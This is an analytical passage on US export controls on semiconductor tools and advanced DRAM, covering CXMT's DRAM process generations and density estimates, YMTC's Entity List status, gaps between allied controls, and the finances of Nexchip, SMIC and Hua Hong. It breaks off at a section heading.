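BIS also added tools that matter particularly for DRAM. Manufacturers build each memory cell's capacitor in a deep, narrow hole. As cells shrink, the holes must become narrower, but the capacitor must still hold enough charge. The rule therefore covers machines that can etch holes less than 40 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide.

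A related control covers machines that line such holes with improved insulators. Machines that can work in holes more than 50 times as deep as they are wide belong to the shared group. Those that can handle a ratio of more than 200 belong to the China-wide group, because BIS associates such deep, narrow holes with 3D DRAM, a future design that stacks memory cells vertically.

The December rule gave exporters eight new warning signs to check for. One is an older factory ordering equipment designed for advanced chips, which SemiAnalysis had accused SMIC of doing. CSIS welcomed the warnings but was disheartened that BIS had taken two years to issue them.

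### A new definition of advanced DRAM

In the same rule, BIS replaced the 18-nanometre test. DRAM now counted as advanced if its cells were smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

The cell area follows from the 6F² layout that CXMT took from Qimonda, where F is the line width. At 18 nanometres, the area is 6 × 18², which is 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.00194 square micrometres. BIS took its figures from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry planning document, and meant them to restate the old standard in measurable terms.

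Six weeks later BIS decided the figures were wrong, because the roadmap described a theoretical cell and the DRAM that factories were making at this level was less dense. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) raised the cell-area limit to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. In the textbook layout, the new cell area corresponds to an F of about 20.8 nanometres.

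Calculating the textbook cell size at 17, 18.5 and 19 nanometres shows the effect on a company like CXMT. CXMT's earlier figure for its process was 17 nanometres, which it reportedly revised to 18.5, and it began production in 2019 with a 19-nanometre process.

| F | Cell area (6F²) | October 2022 rule | December 2024 area limit | January 2025 area limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 nm | 0.00173 µm² | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
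| 18.5 nm | 0.00205 µm² | Not advanced | Not advanced | Advanced |
| 19 nm | 0.00217 µm² | Not advanced | Not advanced | Advanced |

Real cells can be larger than the formula suggests, but a 19-nanometre cell would have to be 20% larger to fall outside the January limit. Even then, the chip could still count as advanced because of its density. A 16-gigabit die exceeded the December density limit only if it was smaller than about 56 square millimetres. Since January 2025, a die of that capacity has exceeded the limit if it is smaller than 80 square millimetres.

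BIS also added a test for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that pass through a die and connect it to others in a stack. A DRAM die with more than 3,000 of them counts as advanced, however large its cells are. Meeting any one of the three tests is enough, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the rule by building HBM from older DRAM.

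BIS acknowledged that the January change would cover DRAM factories that the December definition had missed. According to TrendForce's *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025), the change applied to every process CXMT was running. American toolmakers began withdrawing their staff from CXMT's factories in mid-February 2025, and TrendForce lowered its forecast for the company's output.

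CXMT still kept growing. Wang and colleagues estimate that its capacity was about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and would reach roughly 350,000 by the end of 2026. These figures count wafers rather than working chips, and the withdrawal may have hurt yield more than capacity. Wang and colleagues suspect that CXMT's main process still falls short of the 85 to 90% yield normal for a mature process of its generation, and consider limits on equipment one possible cause.

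CXMT's absence from the Entity List protected it less after January 2025. American suppliers still did not need a licence simply because the buyer was CXMT, but if TrendForce is right about the company's processes, they now needed licences for most of what it wanted to buy from them.

### YMTC on the list, CXMT off it

The United States put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, two months after the first tool controls. Apple had once planned to use YMTC's flash memory in iPhones. According to CSIS, American officials objected to YMTC partly because it had spent years helping Chinese companies develop replacements for American chipmaking tools. They therefore treated it much like a toolmaker, although its main business was memory. YMTC was still on the list in 2026, according to Wccftech's *CXMT, YMTC Removed From Pentagon List, Opening Door for Chinese DRAM Adoption*.

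The two companies faced very different rules:

| Purchase | YMTC, from December 2022 | CXMT, before January 2025 | CXMT, from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American tool | Licence required for any factory | Usually no licence for a factory below the DRAM threshold | Licence required for any factory making advanced DRAM, which TrendForce takes to mean all of them |
| Advanced American tool on the control list | Licence required | Licence required | Licence required |
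| Tool sold from Japan or the Netherlands | Depends mainly on the home government | Depends mainly on the home government | Depends mainly on the home government |

YMTC also introduced a 120-layer process, which Tom's Hardware interpreted as an attempt to stay below the 128-layer threshold. As a listed buyer, YMTC needed a licence for American tools regardless of its chips' layer count, so the new process could not have improved its access to them much.

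Industry sources told CSIS that YMTC's network could still get most American equipment by buying through other companies, especially its subsidiary XMC. BIS left XMC off the list for two years. When it added XMC in December 2024, it also made the company eligible for a new licence exception covering many of the less sensitive tools. XMC could not legally use these tools to make advanced chips, but CSIS worried that it would order them for older products and later use them for advanced ones. Huawei had reportedly chosen XMC as its main partner for making HBM.

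YMTC's technology kept advancing, and its chips had more than 200 layers by early 2025. If CSIS's sources are right about the shell companies, this progress is weak evidence of how a fully enforced listing would affect YMTC.

BIS left CXMT off the list in December 2024, which was conspicuous because it added 140 other organisations that day. CSIS thinks the main reason was commercial, as CXMT was expanding and toolmakers did not want to lose its large orders. It also cites an unconfirmed DIGITIMES report that Japan had argued forcefully against a listing. Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls ‘Under Pressure From Japan’* attributed a similar account to the South China Morning Post. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, is a major supplier to CXMT. Even if Washington had listed CXMT, Japan might have kept approving its companies' sales, and American toolmakers would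 then have lost orders to Japanese ones.

### The gap between the allies

Japan and the Netherlands were slower than the United States to control immersion lithography, the kind of DUV that prints through a film of water. Japan acted nine months after the first American rule, and the Netherlands took 23 months to cover the less advanced immersion machines. In the meantime, a Chinese factory could buy such machines from ASML. It would have needed an American licence to buy them from an American company, though no American company made them.

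The December 2024 rule was supposed to narrow the gap. It extended American jurisdiction to many foreign tools that contain even one chip made with American equipment, as practically every modern machine does. It also dealt with American toolmakers that had moved production to places such as Malaysia and were shipping to China from there. In January 2025 BIS extended the rule for shared tools from 16 listed organisations to any Chinese factory making advanced logic or DRAM, so it could apply to an unlisted company such as CXMT.

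BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union. The new American rules do not apply to Japanese and Dutch companies exporting from their home countries, provided their governments apply equivalent controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel received no exemption. CSIS's government sources described the arrangement as an incentive for South Korea to adopt similar controls.

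Japanese and Dutch controls described as "equivalent" to American ones can still differ in practice. Japan and the Netherlands have fewer officials to investigate how a buyer will use a machine, so it helps them when the United States names particular companies. As of December 2024, neither country had matched American limits on selling components to Chinese toolmakers, so a Chinese company could build its own machine around imported parts.

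The biggest remaining difference is in servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American companies may not maintain tools in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press the allies to stop this servicing. Both companies keep engineers at their customers' factories full-time to calibrate machines and replace parts. Servicing tools in China can bring in up to a quarter of a foreign toolmaker's income.

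Some experts believe that if servicing stopped, advanced Chinese factories would be unable to use these tools within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this because locally hired Chinese engineers do most of the work and could take jobs with the factories. Spare parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine's laser, for example, wears out and usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to provide a substitute, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many other parts.

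CXMT's experience in 2025 somewhat supports ChinaTalk's view, since its factories kept running after American engineers left. But it is little evidence of what would happen if all foreign engineers left, because Dutch and Japanese companies could still service their own machines, including the lithography tools.

### Buying ahead of the rules

Chinese companies had time to prepare for each round of controls. Huawei had built up several years' supply of important American chips in 2020, before restrictions tightened. CSIS reports that Chinese chipmakers bought a huge stockpile of manufacturing equipment between October 2022 and December 2024.

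Much of the delay came before BIS published the December 2024 rules. CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for HBM in February 2024, shortly after American commentators had suggested restricting it and about ten months before BIS restricted it. The rules then gave exporters until 31 December 2024 to comply with the tool controls issued on 2 December, and until 31 January 2025 to comply with the new DRAM definition. Shipments already in transit by then could arrive as late as 3 March 2025.

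CXMT's growth in capacity gives a rough idea of how much equipment it bought. It went from 70,000 to 200,000 wafers a month in two years, so it had to install enough tools to make another 130,000 a month, more than one of its full-sized factories produces. That figure excludes any tools still in storage. Stockpiling is hard to distinguish from ordinary growth because installing a tool early both increases a company's production and protects it against the next rule.

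CSIS considers these delays one of the greatest weaknesses of American policy. Washington updated its controls about once a year, while Chinese companies could place large orders within weeks. The delays spared American toolmakers a sudden loss of sales, but their customers kept the machines and could take them apart to study.

### What Chinese toolmakers can replace

Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to try domestic tools, because an inferior machine could ruin wafers that had already been through weeks of processing. American Affairs, a policy journal, argues that the October 2022 rule changed this by making foreign supply unreliable. Chinese toolmakers gained access to leading factories, where they could find faults and improve their products. Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT was relying more on Chinese equipment for its 2024 expansion.

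Progress has been fastest in etching and deposition, which are also the main steps in making the vertical wires for HBM. ChinaTalk judges Chinese machines for these steps to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. But they may process fewer wafers an hour, and China would struggle to build enough of them quickly to replace all of Tokyo Electron's equipment. AMEC and Naura, two leading Chinese toolmakers, reportedly belong to a group of companies that Huawei has organised to make chips without foreign help.

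Most of the 140 organisations added to the Entity List in December 2024 were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. The US government had thus begun to treat China's ability to make tools as a problem in itself. Chinese chipmakers had already bought foreign machines, which made the problem harder to solve because domestic toolmakers had fewer gaps to fill before a whole production line could work.

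American Affairs expects that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will be able to get half its tools from domestic suppliers, even without government support. Of the remaining tools, lithography machines would be the hardest to replace. A factory can make up for a slow Chinese etcher by buying two, but it has no comparable substitute for ASML's best DUV machines. CXMT therefore has to get more out of the lithography tools it already owns.

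## Making denser DRAM without extreme-ultraviolet lithography

A DRAM maker gets more memory from each wafer by fitting more cells onto it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now print some of their finest layers with EUV machines. CXMT cannot buy these machines, so it must either print finer lines by repeating DUV steps or reshape the cell to take up less room at the same line width. In autumn 2026 it announced progress on both.

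### Inside the memory cell

Each DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, which a transistor connects to the chip's wiring or cuts off from it. The cells sit in a grid, with wordlines running one way and bitlines crossing them. To read a row, the chip puts a voltage on one wordline, which switches on every transistor along it. Each capacitor then shares its charge with its bitline, and an amplifier at the end of the bitline detects whether the voltage has moved slightly up or down. Reading disturbs the stored charge, so the amplifier immediately writes the bit back.

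If the capacitor holds too little charge, the amplifier cannot tell a one from a zero, so manufacturers make capacitors taller as they make them narrower.

The standard cell layout is called 6F² because a cell nominally measures 3F by 2F, where F is the line width. If F is 16 nanometres, that is 48 by 32 nanometres, or 1,536 square nanometres. Real cells are larger. *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025) gives TechInsights' measurements of CXMT's fourth-generation process, which has an F of 16 nanometres. The bitlines are 47.9 nanometres apart, almost exactly 3F, but the wordlines are 41.7 nanometres apart, or 2.6F, so each cell occupies 1,997 square nanometres, or about 7.8F². The same calculation gives between 7.7F² and 7.9F² for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

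This explains why BIS had to correct its definition of advanced DRAM in January 2025. The first limit was 0.0019 square micrometres, so even CXMT's 16-nanometre cells, at 0.0020, were too big to count as advanced. For a cell area of 7.8F², the corrected limit of 0.0026 corresponds to an F of about 18.3 nanometres, close to the original 18-nanometre standard.

### Turning one line into four

In quadruple patterning, the factory uses light only to print the first, coarse set of lines. It makes the finer ones by coating and etching:

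1. The factory prints parallel lines about 96 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre, and etches them into a sacrificial layer. One DUV exposure can manage this spacing.
2. It coats the wafer with a thin, even film, which covers the tops and sides of the lines and the floor between them.
3. It etches straight down. This removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves a thin wall, called a spacer, on each side of every line.
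4. It removes the original lines. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so there are now twice as many lines, 48 nanometres apart.
5. It copies this pattern into another sacrificial layer underneath and repeats steps 2 to 4. The lines are now 24 nanometres apart, and there are four for each one it printed.
6. It etches the pattern into the silicon and uses a separate mask to cut the long lines into the short islands, or active areas, that hold the transistors.

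The thickness of the film sets the width of the final lines, and factories can control a film's thickness much more finely than they can focus light. But small errors in thickness still alter the lines and gaps. If the design calls for lines and gaps of 12 nanometres each and the last film is one nanometre too thick, the lines come out 13 nanometres wide and the gaps alternate between 12 and 10.

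Each round of spacers adds a coating step, at least one etch, a removal step, cleaning and measurement. Each wafer therefore spends longer in the factory, so the factory needs more machines to maintain its monthly output. Every step can also ruin some chips. If a process needed 30 extra steps and each spoiled 0.2% of the chips, the factory would lose about 6% of them. Capacitors are even harder to pattern because they are formed in holes. One way to make the holes is to cross two sets of fine lines, which requires doing much of the procedure twice.

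A single DUV exposure can print lines a little under 80 nanometres apart. Double patterning reduces that spacing to just under 40 nanometres, and quadruple patterning to just under 20. Choe measured active areas 34.0 nanometres apart in CXMT's third generation and 29.8 in its fourth, both too close for double patterning alone. CXMT therefore probably had several years' experience with quadruple patterning, or something like it, before it announced its fifth generation.

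According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap*, Micron took the same approach until its current process, 1γ, which is its first to use EUV, and it stayed competitive with two rivals that had adopted EUV earlier. Choe's measurements of the previous generation support this. Micron's cell was 6 to 8% larger than Samsung's and SK Hynix's, but its chip stored about as much per square millimetre. So the lack of EUV alone does not explain why CXMT was well behind that generation. Micron also had decades of experience and could buy the best etching and deposition machines.

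### What TechInsights measured

The industry labels recent DRAM generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest, and Micron uses Greek letters for the last three. The figures below come from Choe's measurements, except those in the last row. The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring active areas.

| Process | Chip | Active-area half-pitch | F | Cell area | Gigabits per mm² | Leaders' equivalent |
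|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT G1 | 8Gb DDR4 | 22.5 nm | 23.8 nm | 0.0044 µm² | 0.101 | 2y, before 1x |
| CXMT G3 | 8Gb LPDDR4X | 17.0 nm | 18.0 nm | 0.0025 µm² | 0.179 | 1x |
| CXMT G4 | 16Gb DDR5 | 14.9 nm | 16.0 nm | 0.0020 µm² | 0.239 | 1z |
| The three leaders' 1b | 16Gb DDR5 and LPDDR5 | 11.7–12.0 nm | 12.5–13.1 nm | 0.00123–0.00133 µm² | 0.431–0.447 | 1b |
| CXMT G5 | 24Gb LPDDR5X | 11.95 nm (company's figure) | – | – | – | Disputed |

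CXMT's first process was coarser than its 19-nanometre label suggested. TechInsights' *CXMT CXDQ3A8AM-CG 2x nm 8 Gb DDR4 SDRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* gave the line width as 22 nanometres, and Choe's later figure is higher.

G3 may be the process that CXMT first called 17-nanometre and then, as Tom's Hardware reported, restated as 18.5 nanometres to stay outside American controls. If so, the original figure matches the half-pitch of the active areas. F is one nanometre larger, but that still puts G3 at the 18-nanometre limit, and neither measurement supports the 18.5 figure.

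CXMT skipped the 1y generation with G4. By early 2025, Gloway-brand memory modules containing 16-gigabit DDR5 chips made with G4 were on sale. The three leaders had started mass-producing DDR5 chips of that capacity in 2021, so a TechInsights analysis republished by SemiWiki put the gap at three years.

CXMT's G4 chip measures 66.99 square millimetres, while SK Hynix's 1b chip of the same type and capacity measures 37.98. Ignoring waste at the edges, a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 1,055 of CXMT's chips or 1,860 of SK Hynix's. Matching SK Hynix's cell size would not fully close this gap, because CXMT's surrounding circuits also take up more area. Multiplying the cell area by the number of bits shows that cells fill about 51% of CXMT's chip and 57% of SK Hynix's. The rest holds amplifiers, control circuits, connections and spare cells.

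### The fifth generation, by CXMT's account

On 20 September 2026 CXMT said that its fifth-generation platform, G5, had entered mass production. It gave the active-area half-pitch as 11.95 nanometres and said that a G5 wafer holds at least 50% more chips than a G4 wafer, counted as 8-gigabit chips. The first products are two 24-gigabit LPDDR5X chips. A vice president, Luo Xiaodong, called CXMT's process capability "on par with the most advanced mass-produced nodes", according to Reuters' *China's CXMT says new memory-chip platform enters mass production* (2026). Choe told Tom's Hardware that TechInsights had not analysed a G5 chip by early November.

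CXMT's two numbers are at least consistent with each other. If every dimension shrank in proportion to the half-pitch, a G5 cell would have 64% of the area of a G4 cell, so about 55% more cells would fit in the same space. The half-pitch also falls within the range that Choe measured for the leaders' 1b chips. But 50% more chips per wafer implies a density of about 0.36 gigabits per square millimetre, well below the 0.43 to 0.45 of 1b, and Micron is already making chips on a newer process, 1γ, in high volume. Luo's claim therefore looks too strong for the chip as a whole. In June, before CXMT published these figures, Wang and colleagues had rated G5 as equivalent to 1a.

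G5's capacitors are 45 times as tall as they are wide, according to a company statement in Global Times' *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production* (2026). At a width of 25 nanometres, for example, they would be over 1.1 micrometres tall. The American rules of December 2024 cover machines that can etch the holes for such capacitors, so CXMT either had suitable machines already or found others. It told Reuters that it had worked with Chinese toolmakers on critical steps. It also used a metal-gate process that Global Times links to a smaller core array, which could help reduce the space the circuits take up.

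The 50% gain counts all the chips on a wafer, including defective ones. Suppose a G4 wafer holds 100 chips and 80% work, while a G5 wafer holds 150 and 60% work. The new process then delivers 90 good chips instead of 80, a gain of only 12.5%. Early yields are usually low, and TechInsights had expected yield to be a problem for G5, according to DIGITIMES. TechInsights had also expected only sample production in the second half of 2026, so CXMT seems to have moved faster than it predicted.

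### Standing the transistor upright

CXMT's sixth generation uses a different layout, called 4F². In today's cells, current passes from the bitline down one side of the buried wordline, underneath it and up the other side to the capacitor, so the cell needs room on the surface for both ends of the path. In a 4F² cell the transistor stands upright, usually with the bitline below it, the capacitor above it and the wordline alongside or around its middle. The cell needs only the width of one line and one gap in each direction, so it measures 2F by 2F. That is a third less area than 6F², so 50% more cells fit in the same space.

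The 4F² design is especially attractive to a company without EUV. At an F of 18 nanometres, a 4F² cell would ideally take up 0.0013 square micrometres, about the same as the leaders' 1b cells, which have an F of around 12.5 to 13. CXMT has worked on the design for years. It showed an 8-gigabit research array at an engineering conference in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT president says company's first 4F² DRAM will be a server DDR5* (2026). An earlier Tom's Hardware report put that technology's half-pitch at 18 nanometres. CXMT's version wraps the gate around an upright channel, which improves control of the current and reduces leakage.

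In October 2026 CXMT's president, Cao Kanyu, said the company would launch a 4F² server memory module by the end of the year. Samsung's shares fell 7.39% and SK Hynix's 10.09% after the announcement, according to The Korea Times' *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (2026), although investors were also worried about AI spending. Cao did not give the chip's speed, capacity, density or process node. South Korean reports have suggested that the first products may use 4F² only in part.

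At the end of October CXMT said it had validated engineering samples, meaning the design had met its main performance targets on real wafers (Global Times, *CXMT completes engineering sample validation for sixth-generation DRAM technology platform*, 2026). It now promised to send customers samples by the end of the year and to expand production gradually as they approved the product. It added that the new design mattered more for its medium- and long-term competitiveness than for current profits, according to SBS's *중국 창신메모리 "4F² 기반 6세대 D램 시제품 검증…점진적 양산"*. Delivering samples by December would be an achievement, but volume production would still be a long way off.

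### Why the leaders disagree

Micron has dropped 4F² after studying it for two decades. Its technology chief, Scott DeBoer, calls its advantage "a bit of a myth" in Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM*. Every cell still needs a capacitor, and a smaller transistor underneath saves no space unless the capacitors move closer together. DeBoer accepts that manufacturers could build 4F² on older processes, at greater cost and complexity, but sees physical limits to shrinking it further. Micron plans to keep shrinking 6F² and later move to 3D DRAM.

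Judging by measured cell areas, DeBoer's objection is much stronger for Micron than for a company moving from G4 to 4F². Each capacitor in SK Hynix's 1b chip has a space equivalent to a square 35 nanometres across. Cutting that area by a third would leave a square about 29 nanometres across, and the capacitor would have to hold nearly the same charge. In CXMT's G4 chip, the same cut would reduce the width from about 45 nanometres to 36 or 37, which the leaders already manage in mass production.

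It also becomes stronger for CXMT if G5 is as good as the company says. G5 cells would then already be about the size of the leaders' 1b cells, and shrinking them by another third would require packing capacitors more tightly than in any chip Choe measured. CXMT's choice of F will therefore determine whether the sixth generation is much denser than G5 or mainly reaches a similar density with coarser lines.

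DeBoer also said that Micron would need EUV just as much for 4F² as for 6F², according to *美光：長鑫震撼只是煙霧彈*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. This is a good reason not to expect CXMT to keep shrinking a 4F² cell indefinitely without EUV, but it applies less to a first version with relatively coarse lines.

SK Hynix is developing 4F² but wants to get as much as it can from 6F² first. Analysts cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China could gain ground as DRAM makers redesign memory cells* see this as a way to protect yields and keep supply stable. In June 2026, the company presented a 4F² chip at a conference. The chip has shields between the bitlines to reduce electrical noise and an extra gate to control when the transistors switch on, according to VLSI Symposium's *VLSI2026 Technical Tipsheet Simplified Chinese* (2026).

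Samsung is pursuing 4F² and 3D DRAM in parallel. Kwon Seok-joon, a professor of chemical engineering at Sungkyunkwan University, thinks the company sees the change in design as a chance to regain the technological lead. In February 2026 Samsung presented a 16-gigabit 4F² design with the cells on one wafer and the supporting circuits on another. It claims that bonding the two raises the number of chips per wafer by more than 20% without finer lines. Reports in April suggested mass production in 2028, but later ones said there was no firm date.

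Chinese companies have experience with this kind of bonding. YMTC has sold NAND made this way for years and is developing 4F² DRAM. CXMT began working on the technique in 2019.

Predictions that the old layout is nearly finished may be premature. Choe once expected the current type of cell to stop shrinking at 14 nanometres, but later measured it at 12.5. Kwon expects the first 4F² products around 2027 but thinks they will not compete with ordinary DRAM on cost until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

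### How far behind CXMT is

The investment bank Macquarie estimated in October 2026 that CXMT was about two generations behind and that its ordinary DRAM process produced about 65% as much memory per wafer as the industry's best, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

CXMT's own claims for G5 lead to a similar figure. If the leaders' newest chips are a quarter denser than the 1b chips Choe measured, which is roughly the gain Micron expects from its next process, they store about 0.55 gigabits per square millimetre. G5's implied density of 0.36 is about 65% of that. G4 would reach only about 43%, and Wang and colleagues expected it to account for most of CXMT's output in 2026, so CXMT's average wafer may be further behind than Macquarie's figure suggests.

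Wang and colleagues instead compared costs, estimating that in the first quarter of 2026 CXMT spent over 30% more per bit of DDR5 than the three leaders. Getting 65% as much memory from each wafer would make each bit cost 54% more if wafers cost everyone the same. Both estimates can be right, because the leaders also make DDR5 on older processes and CXMT's wafers may cost less to process. In Asianet Newsable's *SKHY, MU, Samsung's Memory Technology Lead Over China's CXMT Unlikely To Narrow*, Rolf Bulk of the research firm Futurum puts the cost gap slightly lower, at 20 to 30%, though he places CXMT two to three generations behind.

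A 30% cost gap matters less when memory prices are high. If the leaders spend $1.00 to make a given amount of memory and CXMT spends $1.30, a price of $5.00 gives them gross margins of 80% and 74%. At a price of $1.20, the leaders still make $0.20, while CXMT loses $0.10.

Nomura, a Japanese bank, puts the gap in manufacturing technology at three years or more. The National Academy of Engineering of Korea estimates that China is two to three years behind Korea in DRAM. TechInsights had earlier compared the dates of similar products and also put the gap at three years for G4. The methods differ, but together these estimates give little sign that CXMT has become much less far behind in time since early 2025, even though its chips have become much denser.

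Nomura expects CXMT to make 4F² chips in volume only in 2027 or 2028. Micron plans to start mass production of its next process, 1δ, in the second half of 2027.

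## Nexchip and the growth of Chinese legacy-chip production

Nexchip, the other chipmaker that Hefei founded, earns most of its money from very old processes, while CXMT is trying to catch up with the newest DRAM processes. In the third quarter of 2026, 84% of Nexchip's revenue came from processes of 90 nanometres and above, according to its *截至2026年9月30日止三个月未经审计业绩公布* (2026). Its sales grew by a fifth in a year, to 3.25 billion yuan. American export controls barely affect this business directly, though they may have helped it indirectly.

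### What Nexchip makes

Display drivers brought in about 57% of that revenue, image sensors 27% and all other chips, including power-management chips, 17%. None of these products gains much from very small transistors. A display driver has to put several volts or more on a panel's wiring, which would destroy the tiny transistors in a modern processor. An image sensor, the chip behind a camera lens, needs pixels large enough to catch light and turn it into electric charge. A power-management chip converts a supply voltage into the lower voltages that other chips need, so some of its transistors have to carry large currents.

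Chips made at 55 nanometres and below, Nexchip's most advanced category, supplied only 16% of its revenue in the third quarter, up from 10% a year earlier. Even the 28-nanometre production it is preparing would be well short of the American threshold of 16 or 14 nanometres for logic chips, so American toolmakers can sell it most ordinary equipment without a licence. Lithography is a partial exception, because factories normally print 28-nanometre chips with immersion DUV machines, and the Netherlands has controlled exports of even the less advanced of these machines since September 2024.

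### Eighth place, then ninth

Nexchip earned 0.8% of global foundry revenue in 2025, according to TrendForce figures cited by MForum.ru (2026). It competes with Vanguard, a Taiwanese foundry affiliated with TSMC, for eighth place in the industry. The 2025 figures below are from Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), and the 2026 figures are from TrendForce's *Strong AI Demand and Early Consumer Electronics Inventory Build* (2026) and *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

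| Quarter | Nexchip's revenue | Vanguard's revenue | Nexchip's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $409 million | $412 million | 8th |
| Fourth, 2025 | $388 million | $406 million | 9th |
| First, 2026 | $400 million | just under $400 million | 8th |
| Second, 2026 | $447 million | $451 million | 9th |

DIGITIMES's *China's Nexchip breaks into foundry top eight* (2026) reported that Nexchip overtook Vanguard in revenue for the first time in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce attributes this to early orders from television and computer makers, which use much of what Nexchip produces. But Nexchip had also met its 2025 sales target and put off some deliveries until the new year, according to 聯合新聞網's *去年第4季全球前十大晶圓代工產值季增2.6% 台積電市占70.4%穩居第一*. Its revenue fell by $21 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, and its lead over Vanguard in the next quarter was only a few million dollars, so the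 delayed deliveries could account for the whole lead.

Vanguard regained eighth place in the second quarter because it makes more of the power chips that AI servers need. Nexchip was busier than before, but its revenue grew more slowly than Vanguard's. Its share of the world market has stayed at about 0.8%.

### Profits and the new plant

Li (2026) reported in *China foundry Nexchip breaks beyond display chips* that Nexchip's revenue rose but its profit fell in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Image sensors reached a quarter of revenue, which made the company less dependent on display drivers. In March, Nexchip announced that it would raise wafer prices by 10% from 1 June, citing more expensive raw materials and geopolitical instability. People in the industry doubted that the increase would apply to every product.

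Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 22.3% to 25.5% in the third quarter. Profit for shareholders was 229 million yuan, 5% more than a year earlier. Broker research summarised in 中财网's *晶合集成Q3营收新高 毛利率跃升+四期扩产落地* (2026) attributes the higher margin mainly to the price increase, while Nexchip credits higher sales volumes.

Nexchip's accounts fit its own explanation better. Excluding depreciation, its cost of sales rose by about 8.5% from the second quarter to the third, while revenue rose by 9.9%. These costs, such as materials and power, depend largely on how many wafers a factory processes, so most of the extra revenue probably came from extra wafers. Higher material prices may explain part of the rise in costs, in which case the price increase would account for more of the revenue growth. Nexchip also expects its margin to fall back to between 20% and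 24% in the fourth quarter, which would be odd if higher prices were the main cause of the revenue growth.

Depreciation equalled 36% of Nexchip's revenue in the third quarter, and it will soon rise. In January 2026 the company began a project to build a plant with capacity for 55,000 wafers a month at 40 and 28 nanometres. The plant will cost 35.5 billion yuan and will make image sensors, drivers for OLED screens and ordinary logic chips. Nexchip started moving equipment into it in the fourth quarter of 2026, and the brokers expect full production in 2028.

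Nexchip sold shares in Hong Kong at HK$32.30 each to help finance its growth. They began trading on 10 July 2026 and opened 11.5% higher, according to Leung in *Nexchip rises 11.5pc on IPO debut, Befar slumps 21.3pc*. The sale raised 6.37 billion yuan, less than a fifth of the cost of the new plant. The company assigned over half of the proceeds to research, chiefly on a 22-nanometre process. Nexchip already had about 23 billion yuan of borrowings at the end of September. In its prospectus, it warned investors about its heavy need for capital, its reliance on a few customers and changes in trade policy, according to Hsiao (2026) in *China's third-largest pure-play foundry's HK filing shows growth, but also rising risks*.

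### SMIC, Hua Hong and Samsung

Nexchip is the smallest of China's three main foundries. Hua Hong, based in Shanghai, is nearly three times its size and specialises in power chips, microcontrollers and a kind of flash memory that holds a device's start-up code. SMIC is larger than the other two combined.

| | SMIC | Hua Hong | Nexchip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world foundry revenue, 2025 | 5.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
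| Share, second quarter of 2026 | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $3.19 billion | $987 million | 3.25 billion yuan |
| Gross margin, third quarter | 29.9% | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| Revenue from mainland China, third quarter | 90.8% | 77% | 61% |

The market shares come from TrendForce and cover the whole Hua Hong group, while the other Hua Hong figures are for its main listed company. Feng reports in *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand* that the listed company completed its purchase of a sister firm, Huali, during the quarter.

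SMIC's factories were running at 97.3% of capacity. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) calculates that SMIC's average revenue per wafer was 11% higher than a year earlier, partly because its product mix had changed. SMIC sold 21% more wafers, so higher volume contributed more to its revenue growth than higher revenue per wafer did.

In the second quarter, SMIC's share of the foundry market came within half a percentage point of that of Samsung, the world's second-largest foundry. SMIC had revenue of $3.01 billion and Samsung $3.26 billion. The gap had been 7.0 points in the third quarter of 2023 and 2.6 points at the end of 2024, according to 张 (2026) in *只差0.5个百分点！中芯国际晶圆代工逼近三星*. SMIC's revenue has more than doubled since early 2023, but its market share has stayed between 5.1% and 6.0%. The gap narrowed because Samsung's share roughly halved. An analyst quoted by 张 attributes this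 decline to poor yields on Samsung's most advanced processes, which drove away large customers. SMIC had little to do with those losses because it cannot make such chips.

China's three major foundries have lost share of the world market. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, added up TrendForce's figures and found that their combined share was 8.5% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 8.8% in 2025 and about 9.7% in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*. He concludes that China's expansion in older processes has not yet increased its global share.

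That comparison is a little unfair to the Chinese companies, because TSMC's AI chip sales have swollen the total. Leaving out TSMC and Samsung gives a rough picture of the market for older chips, in which the three Chinese foundries had about 38% of revenue in 2025 and 39% in the second quarter of 2026. Their share is already very large, but over the past year they have grown only slightly faster than their competitors. These figures are shares of revenue, and their share of wafers may be higher.

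### How much of SMIC is legacy

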